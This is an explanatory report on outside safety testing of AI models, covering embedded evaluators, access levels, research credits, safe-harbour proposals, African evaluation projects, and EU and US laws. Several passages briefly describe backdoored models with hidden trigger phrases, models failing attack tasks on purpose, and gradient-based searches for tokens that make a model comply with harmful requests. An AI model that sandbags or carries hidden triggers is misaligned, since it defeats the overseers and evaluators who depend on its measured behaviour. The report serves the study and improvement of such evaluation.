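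Auditors embedded at a company also face social pressure. Chiodo expects them to make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. The best protection is probably the right to publish. Anthropic has given up the power to block METR's reports and can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

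### Whether smaller developers lose evaluators

This new work at frontier companies could leave fewer evaluators for everyone else. Six Apollo staff working at OpenAI for four months is about 4,150 hours of work. The ten-person company's budget allowed 240 hours for its first round of outside testing, so Apollo could have done about 17 such rounds in the same time.

Embedded work might also take up the time between frontier releases when evaluators could have tested a small developer's model. A team that tests a model for three weeks is soon free again, but a team working inside a company stays busy between releases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that some of her colleagues had spent the last few months on a single investigation at Anthropic.

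However, no published data show that smaller developers have lost evaluators in this way. Finding out would require evaluators' records of who asked for a test, how long they waited and how many were turned away. Any effect may also be small so far, because Apollo and METR were mostly testing frontier models before the embedded work began, so small developers were already getting little of their time. And someone who studies a huge training run for signs of deception may not be the right person to attack a small model's cyber safeguards.

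Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year on building capacity, which could increase the supply of outside testing in the longer run. One percent of that would pay for about 75 rounds at the $53,000 per round in the ten-person company's budget. Accenture will also train evaluators who may later work elsewhere. But nothing in the announcements reserves any of this capacity for smaller developers. The extra demand will probably push up testers' fees until enough new people are trained.

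### Should testing follow capability?

If testing effort should be proportionate to a model's capability and risk, the ten-person company can't expect six experts for four months.

Whether a developer's models have a recorded outside tester is only loosely related to how capable they are. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies largely because their models were among the most capable, yet five of them still had no named outside tester in July, including xAI, which could certainly afford one. Among companies with the most capable models, outside testing seems to depend a lot on whether the company wants it.

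The timing also suggests that outside testing doesn't depend on capability alone. GPT-5 had nine named outside testers in 2025, and the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in UK AISI's cyber tests. An open-weight model that reached GPT-5's level in 2026 could be expected to receive roughly the same attention, but the July index shows no outside tester for DeepSeek's V4 before its release.

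The usual argument, from differential harm, is that a model no more capable than an existing one has less need of outside testing, because attackers who already have the existing model gain little from the new one. This argument is weaker when the existing model is closed and the new one has open weights, because OpenAI can block some of GPT-5's users, while nobody can monitor or withdraw downloaded weights. A near-frontier open-weight model therefore deserves an outside test before release more than some closed models that get one.

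For most weaker models, a light, automated round by an outsider would be enough.

### What a missing report can prove

Someone may have tested a model even if no test has been published. In 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. OpenAI says that some evaluators, including government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private. Chiodo's roughly 30 audits are more than three times the number of companies in the index, and a small developer could easily have hired someone like him under a confidentiality agreement.

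If a developer doesn't mention outside testing, how strongly that suggests there was none depends on how often developers report such tests. Suppose outsiders test half of all models. If developers report 80% of those tests, a model with no reported test still has a 17% chance of having been tested. If they report only 30%, the chance is 41%. The lack of a report is therefore stronger evidence that no test took place when a company publishes long system cards and names its testers whenever it can than when a start-up publishes a one-page model card.

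Z.ai stated that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. The evidence is weaker for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which did not return the 2026 survey, so the index shows only that the institute found no public record of such tests. Even if these companies did commission tests, customers can't rely on tests that nobody has disclosed.

Naming the tester doesn't show that the test was thorough. The evaluator may have had less than three weeks, and the developer may have written the only public summary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but explicitly did not assess whether the model would follow its intended goals. A reader who saw only METR's name in a list of testers could wrongly assume that it had assessed both.

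## Studies of access terms and who sets them

What a developer lets evaluators use can greatly affect how much they learn about its model. The developer usually also sets the price, the daily limit on questions and the rules on what testers may ask. Researchers have studied these terms by reading usage policies, programme rules and the records of finished projects.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed what frontier developers have given outside evaluators and what else researchers have done with open-weight models. They treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate needs, and combine them into three levels.

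| Level | What the evaluator gets | A cyber test this allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Versions with and without safety training, the model's written reasoning, a way to switch off safety filters, basic information, at least 20 business days | Give both versions the same attack task, to find out whether the released model can't do it or only refuses |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, the probability of each output token, the filters' responses and details of the developer's own test methods | Fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks and check whether it completes tasks it used to fail |
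| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal workings, full access to the filters, detailed training-data records, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days | Look for internal signs that the model is failing an attack task on purpose |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it provides far more than a paying customer gets. A start-up that builds on a closed model therefore usually has less than AL1 access, even when it tests its own product.

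The token probabilities available at AL2 can greatly reduce the sampling an evaluator needs. If a model starts to comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. An evaluator who can read the probability of each possible first word may find that 0.1% chance in a single query. A compliant first word doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, so the evaluator would still need to sample some full answers, but would know which prompts to concentrate on.

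Evaluators have often had less time than any of the levels allows. Apollo and UK AISI, for example, had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. One kind of access also doesn't fully replace another. For example, an evaluator with complete training records but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find a hidden trigger in it.

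Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a leaked fine-tuning recipe could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think frontier developers could offer AL2 today, with non-disclosure agreements and controlled interfaces. They relied on public information, and part of their account is already out of date. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had received more than 20 business days of access, but embedded evaluators now stay for months.

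### What black-box tests miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for deeper access. It lists the techniques that each kind of access allows. An auditor with black-box access can run sets of questions and attack the model by hand or with a program that tries variations. The most efficient attacks require white-box access because they use gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output.

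Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million ways to change one of the 20. An auditor with access to gradients can roughly rank all of these changes at once, while one with only black-box access has to try them out. This advantage is smaller in practice, because an auditor can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one.

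Some failures are almost impossible to find with black-box access. Someone could train a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a particular phrase, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase is very unlikely to type it. A black-box auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. If a filter blocked it, the result is no longer valid once the provider changes the filter.

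Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. The ten-person company lacks much of this for its own model. It can inspect every parameter, but it knows only the data it used for fine-tuning, and may be unable to find out whether the original developer trained the model on the questions in a public cyber test.

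Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo, which would benefit from deeper access. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 taxonomy, so the two papers do not independently support each other. However, the technical points are easy to check on open-weight models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it calls the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that querying an AI system many times is easy and that the answers are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough. An auditor should query the finished product to learn what customers will experience, but needs to get past the safeguards to rule out a dangerous ability.

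An auditor's results reflect what customers see only if the auditor queries the same system. When Encarnación and colleagues tested ChatGPT, they found that the model often answered a question in one setting that it had refused in another. To collect enough answers from the chat window, they had to run automated browsers with delays and rotating network addresses. A start-up would need similar engineering to test a product that its customers reach through someone else's chat window.

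### Free credits and their terms

A tester without special access can pay for a closed model like any other customer, or ask the developer for free credits. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by Mozilla, examined the terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. At the time, Anthropic offered researchers $1,000 in credits but did not let them fine-tune its models and did not exempt them from its usage policy. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications and did not reply to unsuccessful applicants.

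Companies also donated credits to a US government pilot that distributed them to American researchers. OpenAI contributed up to $1.25 million, including $1 million for work on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. Anthropic supported ten researchers on climate projects and excluded research on Claude.

The best access terms in the review were at a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, where 2,244 people tested models from several companies through interfaces with high rate limits and no bans for inappropriate prompts. The organisers supplied secure laptops to prevent abuse. Providers can evidently relax their rules for testers under controlled conditions, at least for a short event.

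Free access has grown since the review, but mostly for people doing other kinds of research. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announces free access for 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026), the programme begins with 10,000 users and is part of a $250 million initiative to support science. The ten-person company is not an academic institution, but it might have a better chance with a separate programme in which OpenAI gives credits to maintainers of important open-source software. OpenAI decides at its "sole discretion" who gets what.

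OpenAI offers people who study the risks of AI up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months. It will not extend or renew them. It now reviews applications only once a quarter, and the credits can take another four weeks to arrive, so someone who applies just after a review could wait about four months. OpenAI states the 12-month limit on its own page, where it also refers applicants to a publication policy, although Adan and colleagues list the length of these grants as undisclosed.

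OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also prohibit transferring credits to another user. OpenAI can suspend or end a credit balance under its agreement with the user, and can change the terms at any time by posting a new version.

$1,000 pays for about 540 rollouts at the average price of $1.84, less than half as many as the ten-person company budgeted for. At $32 each, it pays for 31. A start-up that builds on an OpenAI model could use the credits for those rollouts. The ten-person company could use them only for a judge or auditor model, because its own model runs on a rented GPU.

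Rate limits can stop a test that a developer could otherwise afford. If a service allows 1,000 prompts a day, the 30,000 clean answers needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 take 30 days to collect, longer than the 20 business days in AL1. Commercial services offer tiers with higher limits, but Harrington and Vermeulen note that these can become expensive.

### Suspended accounts and the safe-harbour proposal

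A safety tester and an attacker may send a model the same prompts, so a provider that blocks attackers will sometimes block testers too. Harrington and Vermeulen report that enforcement rates seemed low overall, but that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several accounts belonging to researchers testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material, and did not refund them.

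*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for people who test released models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would commit the developer not to sue testers who follow its policy for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts. To keep attackers from claiming the same protection, developers could let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise testers, or explain each suspension and hear appeals.

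Testers face uncertain legal risk. American law makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, and companies can sue under the same statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with legitimate access to information do not break this law by using that access for an improper purpose. A tester who only violates a provider's terms may therefore be safe, but Harrington and Vermeulen consider it unclear how the law applies to attacks on AI models. The Department of Justice has said it will not prosecute good-faith security research. That policy may not cover a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, because such encouragement is not obviously a security flaw.

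Longpre et al. base their account of the problem on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They report a "strong impression" from these discussions that knowing someone at OpenAI helps an applicant get into its research programmes. Harrington and Vermeulen repeat this but cite Longpre et al., so it is still one group's impression. Nobody can check it without a list of who applied and who got in.

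Developers had adopted only part of the proposal by August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly protected good-faith security research, but Harrington and Vermeulen could not establish that any of the six companies protected safety research more broadly. Under its current research programme, OpenAI still holds researchers to its usage policies and tells anyone whose account it wrongly suspends to appeal. An appeal is useful, but testing stops until it is resolved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened schemes that relax their cyber safeguards for approved organisations. These would help a cyber tester more than a promise not to sue, but the companies still decide whom to approve.

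A commercial developer might not qualify for a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues want to protect public-interest research, and Harrington and Vermeulen define external researchers as people who work on a non-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. The ten-person company is testing a product it hopes to sell. But it may still send a provider hundreds of requests to write attack prompts if it uses that provider's model as an auditor. A safe harbour based on what the tester does, instead of who employs them, would cover the company.

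### Who controlled the test in twelve African projects

Free credits and a safe harbour would let more people run tests, but the provider would still control the resources. Adan and colleagues studied how much this matters to evaluators in Africa. They examined each project on four dimensions:

- Power is control over the test, which they divide in two. Design authority is control over the harms, tasks and scoring. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access.
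- Access covers the terms on which other people supply these resources, including who is eligible, for how long and whether they can renew.
- Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model.
- Independence is whether the evaluators can choose what to test, run it, publish the results and keep going without anybody else's approval.

The researchers searched for projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found over 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three of the researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They do not report how often they disagreed at first.

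| Who designed the test | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in two international joint tests, two medical studies | None or minimal in the joint tests, not assessed in the medical studies |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Partly the African team | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
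| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark, a review of AI in universities | Only over their written analysis |

Only two projects reached high independence, and design authority alone never raised a project above partial.

Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It trained and tested its own models and released them openly. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost about $50 at the H100 rate of $2.50 an hour. The whole project must have cost far more, since it also required curating 270 hours of training audio.

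SAfriSenti had no outside funding. South African universities collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages to test whether models could identify the feelings expressed in them. The universities used their own computers, paid for some cloud services and relied on volunteers to label the tweets.

IrokoBench used human translators to put three tests into 17 African languages. It depended on five short-term sources of support, including credits from Oracle and OpenAI. The team chose the tests and published freely, but had to apply to each supporter separately and had no computing power secured for testing later models.

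### Joint tests by ten institutes

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes to check whether the pattern was specific to Africa. They made one record for each member in each test, 29 in all. The report on the first test, a pilot in November 2024, names only its three leaders, so seven of those records contain no documented role.

The reports name three institutes that ran models in the pilot exercise, four in the second and six in the third. The lead institutes were always among them. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, while the EU's AI Office ran cyber tests in the third without designing new ones. Kenya and Canada took part in both later exercises but have no documented role in running models in any of the three.

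Kenya's part in designing tests grew. In the February 2025 test of languages and cybersecurity, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. By the July 2025 test of AI agents, they had created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own rules.

Permission from AI companies was probably not the main obstacle in the earlier language test. The test used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and Singapore's free Moonshot software. Kenya could have downloaded and run all three if it had the computers and staff. However, the records contain no agreed right to reuse the test data, and they do not indicate whether Kenya wanted to run the models.

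Adan and colleagues also suggest that control over a test affects how well it works for each participant. In the agent test, automated scores differed from human reviewers' scores most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network and Kenya did not run the models, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

Their appendix, however, reports that disagreement in the earlier language test was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan helped lead that exercise and ran its own tests. Local control evidently doesn't prevent errors, though it may make them easier to find and fix.

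### How much the coding decides

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence. Their main finding, that no team that designed its own test and ran it on borrowed resources scored above partial independence, follows almost entirely from those definitions. They call a team partially independent if it controls design and publication but uses infrastructure that somebody can withdraw, so a team on borrowed resources cannot score higher, however freely it works.

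The study also seems to code borrowed resources inconsistently. Its stated rule is that credits from a provider count as partial infrastructure authority and philanthropic grants count as full authority. Lelapa AI used free Microsoft credits and is coded "partial", but Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench also relied on credits and their infrastructure is coded as external. There may be good reasons for this, since outside partners supplied infrastructure for AfroBench and several of Uhura's authors worked for OpenAI. But if all three were recoded as "partial", the only projects left with design authority and no infrastructure authority would be the two that never ran a model.

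The models a project tests may also explain some of the difference. Sunbird and SAfriSenti worked with models they could run themselves, while Uhura tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a team with its own data centre would have needed those companies' permission to use their models. Lelapa is an exception, because it trained and tested its own model but ran it on a provider's computers.

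A provider blocking a finding, or a project stopping because its credits ran out, would be stronger evidence. The study describes no blocked findings, and all three credit-funded benchmarks were published. It does show that none of the five capability-benchmarking projects had documented access to computing power beyond the current project. Even the highly independent projects, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, therefore had no guarantee that they could test next year's models.

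The sample is small and comes entirely from public documents. "Not documented" may mean only that nobody wrote it down, and reports probably describe the leaders' work most fully. National income also can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich but translated and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi while others ran the models. Canada may have preferred that job. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle the question.

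The records indicate that people can contribute a great deal to a test and still have no documented way to run it again.

### A smaller developer on borrowed credits

Adan and colleagues write that their framework also fits evaluators who test their own models, as Sunbird and Lelapa did. Both were in a similar position to the ten-person company, except that neither was testing for dangerous abilities.

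The company controls its weights, its rented GPU and its choice of tests, but if it uses free credits for the judge, the provider controls the scoring. The provider might cancel the credits or retire the judge halfway through a comparison between two versions of the model. Scores from a new judge may not be comparable with the old ones, so the company would have to score the first 5,000 answers again and check the new judge by hand. At the prices in its budget, this would cost $1,650, compared with $150 to run the original judge.

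The company can avoid this by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy. A weaker judge that nobody can withdraw may be better for comparing versions over several years, as long as it passes the human check. If the company needs a closed judge, it should look for a provider that keeps model versions fixed and announces when it will retire them. Harrington and Vermeulen found that Google did this for Gemini in 2024.

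Design authority helps a developer less than it helps an outside evaluator. A company that chooses its own tests, runs them on its own machines and decides whether to publish would count as highly independent under this framework. A customer might reasonably trust its results less, because the company could choose easy tests. To be credible, a small developer needs to be able to run and repeat its tests without a provider's approval, but somebody else should have a say in which tests it runs.

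Adan and colleagues recommend renewable access that lasts several years. For a small developer, a longer term could matter more than a larger grant. At $150 per release, $1,000 in credits would pay for the judge on six releases. If the credits expire after 12 months and the company releases one version a year, it can use them for only one.

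## Legal texts on duties and help for smaller developers

A law can require a small developer to test its models, help it do so, or both. The European Union has both kinds of rules, but they mostly apply to different companies. Several American states impose duties on the largest developers but few on smaller ones.

### The European code's outside tests

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are models whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Providers must evaluate these models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply, and providers that don't sign it must comply another way.

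The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers these models. Under Appendix 3.4, members of a testing team should have qualifications such as a PhD, three years of relevant work or having developed a widely used test. The developer has to give them adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, along with computing power, engineering support and enough time. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.

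Appendix 3.5 also requires outside evaluators, with the same resources. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. They can presumably still charge a fee, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one AI company would struggle to meet this requirement. This gives evaluators some reason to take on more clients, perhaps including small ones.

A developer can skip the outside test for a given risk in two situations. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was on the market before the code came out or has since been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know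 of any other difference that would make it riskier. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

In the other situation, the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

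Neither exemption depends on the developer's size. The code does make some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, and for small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), which have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 staff:

- They may give less detail in their report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints".
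- They may give one board member the job of overseeing risk, where a larger company would normally use a committee. The board can also review the company's risk management itself, without an internal audit department.
- They may contact the AI Office about outside evaluation, and it "may provide support or resources".

The preamble adds that the law allows exemptions from some reporting commitments. But a small company still has to arrange the outside test, and the AI Office doesn't have to help.

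ACT | The App Association, a trade group, complained that the code's third draft effectively held small companies to the same standards as major developers. That draft compared the required rigour with that of leading scientific journals, and let an SME negotiate an alternative with the AI Office. The association thought the negotiation would be unpredictable and hard to manage without lawyers. The final code softened the standard somewhat by dropping the comparison with journals, but it also dropped the right to negotiate.

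### A small company above the threshold

Suppose a company of 60 people with a turnover of €10 million trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If its H100 processors run at 40% of their peak speed, the training takes about 8.4 million GPU-hours, or $21 million at $2.50 an hour. An investor could pay for that, so a company can count as small under the law and still cross the threshold.

The company has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it should prepare to comply in the meantime. Under the code, it has to approve its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release.

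The company would like to use the exemption for similarly safe models, but it needs a reference model. A developer can use one of its own earlier models, but this company has none. It can use another developer's model only if it has all the information it would need to assess that model in full, including the weights, and a competitor is unlikely to hand this over. An open-weight model might qualify if its developer has published enough about it, but the new model must be no more capable than the reference, and a company spending $21 million wants a more capable one. The exemption is much more useful to a frontier developer that releases a smaller version of its own flagship.

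If the company's call for evaluators stays open for 20 business days and testing takes another 20, the two steps take eight weeks. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Two testers for each risk, working eight-hour days at $150 an hour for the 20 days of testing, would cost $192,000. That is under 1% of the training cost, so for this company the price matters less than finding eight qualified people who are available.

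If no suitable evaluator accepts, the company records its search, explains the missing test in its report and may release the model if it still judges the risks acceptable. It makes sense that a busy evaluator can't block a release. But well-known developers will rarely struggle to find an evaluator, so the companies that use this exemption will tend to be little-known ones whose models nobody else has tested. It would be better if the AI Office had to test those models itself, or at least find someone who would.

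After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, with the developer bearing the cost. A company with open weights can meet part of the duty by letting evaluators download the model.

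The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they warn that there may be hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If each model takes 160 working days of outside testing, as assumed above, 15 models a year would occupy about 11 full-time evaluators, and 200 models about 145. The experts want the Commission to consider raising the threshold, taking account of capabilities as well as computing power, and letting providers contest the presumption quickly. They also want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, though a unit of that size could still give each of 200 developers only a little help.

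### Sandboxes, lower fees and testing facilities

Most of the AI Act's help for small companies applies to high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. Every member state has to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. SMEs get priority and normally pay nothing. When an outside body has to certify a high-risk system, Article 62 requires lower fees for SMEs, in proportion to their size.

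The Act also directs sandbox participants to the EU's testing and experimentation facilities, where companies can try out products such as farm robots. The facilities cover health care, farming, manufacturing and smart cities. They would be less useful for testing whether a language model helps someone attack a network.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and extended part of this help to SMCs.

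| Provision | SMEs | SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documents for high-risk systems | Yes | Added in 2026 |
| Quality management in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Added in 2026 |
| Priority in a possible EU-level sandbox | Added in 2026 | Added in 2026 |
| Simplified quality management | Extended in 2026 from the smallest companies to all independent SMEs | No |
| Free sandbox access | Yes | Not extended |
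| Lower certification fees | Yes | Not extended |

The regulation also gave governments until August 2027 to open their sandboxes and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Some small companies may have to wait for help, but most of the duties it relates to will take effect even later.

If the AI Office opens an EU-level sandbox, it will cover mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The 60-person company could apply with a chatbot built on its own model, but the ten-person company probably could not. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The ten-person company could try a national sandbox, where the law guarantees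 it a controlled environment and a supervisor, but not computing power or someone to attack its model.

The amended Act offers more to a start-up that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must describe known failures and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. That could give the start-up more than the black-box access a paying customer normally has. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider's lawyers will probably recommend doing so.

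### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models. All of them concentrate on large frontier developers.

| Law | Main duties apply to | Duties most relevant to testing | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with over 10^26 FLOP and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | January 2026 |
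| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an annual independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first in any state to require such audits. California's law requires large developers to explain their use of outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by stating that it used none.

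SB 53 also has lighter duties for a developer that crosses the computing threshold with less revenue. Such a developer has to publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework. At the prices above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $176 million. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend that and remain below the revenue line for years. Its model could be as dangerous as a large company's, so revenue seems a poor measure of how much testing a model needs, though a better one of who can pay for it.

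The 60-person company is below California's computing threshold by a factor of eight, and the ten-person company is much further below it. The most relevant help in SB 53 is a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to widen access to computing power. The law calls for a consortium to produce the plan by January 2027, provided the legislature funds the work. If the state builds the cluster, small developers could benefit from hours set aside for safety tests, though computing is a minor part of their testing costs.

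### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to assess AI companies. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that obligations would depend on what a system can do, and that companies using only other people's AI tools would have the lightest obligations.

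The state laws impose all their main duties at once when a company's revenue passes $500 million. Congress could avoid this by increasing the duties gradually as companies grow, which would at least give them time to prepare.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are two rival bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

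- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before anyone releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

Of these texts, MONITOR could be the hardest on a developer with no earlier product, which would have nothing to sell during a two-month wait for approval, while a frontier developer could keep selling its previous model. The SAFE AI Act could spare companies from hiring an evaluator, but a few government teams could easily spend all their time at the largest companies.

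All three are aimed at advanced models, so they would place little burden on the ten-person company. The company would also gain little unless the new regulator published its tests or offered to run them for anyone who asked. Such a service could cost the government relatively little once the tests existed, and it might help small developers more than lighter duties would, since the duties don't apply to them anyway.

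### California's certified verifiers

California has also passed a law on AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider an auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from clients when deciding whether it qualifies. An IVO may charge a client "reasonable market rates", but its pay can't depend on what it finds.

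Nobody has to hire an IVO. A developer sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit done under one of the law's standards, and the court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. The law doesn't cap fees, subsidise small clients or require an IVO to accept them. It lists start-ups among the groups the agency should consult as appropriate, and it requires the working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies.

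The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It gives the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order moved the deadline up to May 2027. No organisation can therefore be a certified IVO yet. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will make it illegal to carry out certain AI audits in California without registering.

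Those audits check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. A small developer to which the frontier laws don't apply may have few such controls to check. An ordinary test of whether its model helps attackers might fall outside the scheme, and would then give the developer no clear advantage in court. The ten-person company should ask whether the scheme covers such a test before it pays extra for a certified auditor.

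The agency has to accept similar audits where practicable, so companies could save money by reusing earlier ones. According to Mondaq, the saving is significant for companies that have already paid for audits under other standards. These will mostly be larger companies, at least at first.

### Would verifiers compete on quality or on price?

California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit, as the bill's source. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed verifiers compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Companies that opt in get a sign of trustworthiness and more legal certainty. Fathom argues that governments can't keep up with the technology and that companies can't be trusted to grade themselves. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), one of whom runs Fathom, point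 out that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

California's version is weaker than the one Fathom backed. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes an earlier bill that would have shielded developers from liability if they met a private verifier's standards. The essay reports that the bill failed, but the legislature later passed it without the shield. Connecticut has a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. As in California, certification there helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it.

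Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and an agency that refused the top rating could lose the bank to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for bad ratings would come years later and would not threaten their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to similarly do the legal minimum, and to compete on speed and cost.

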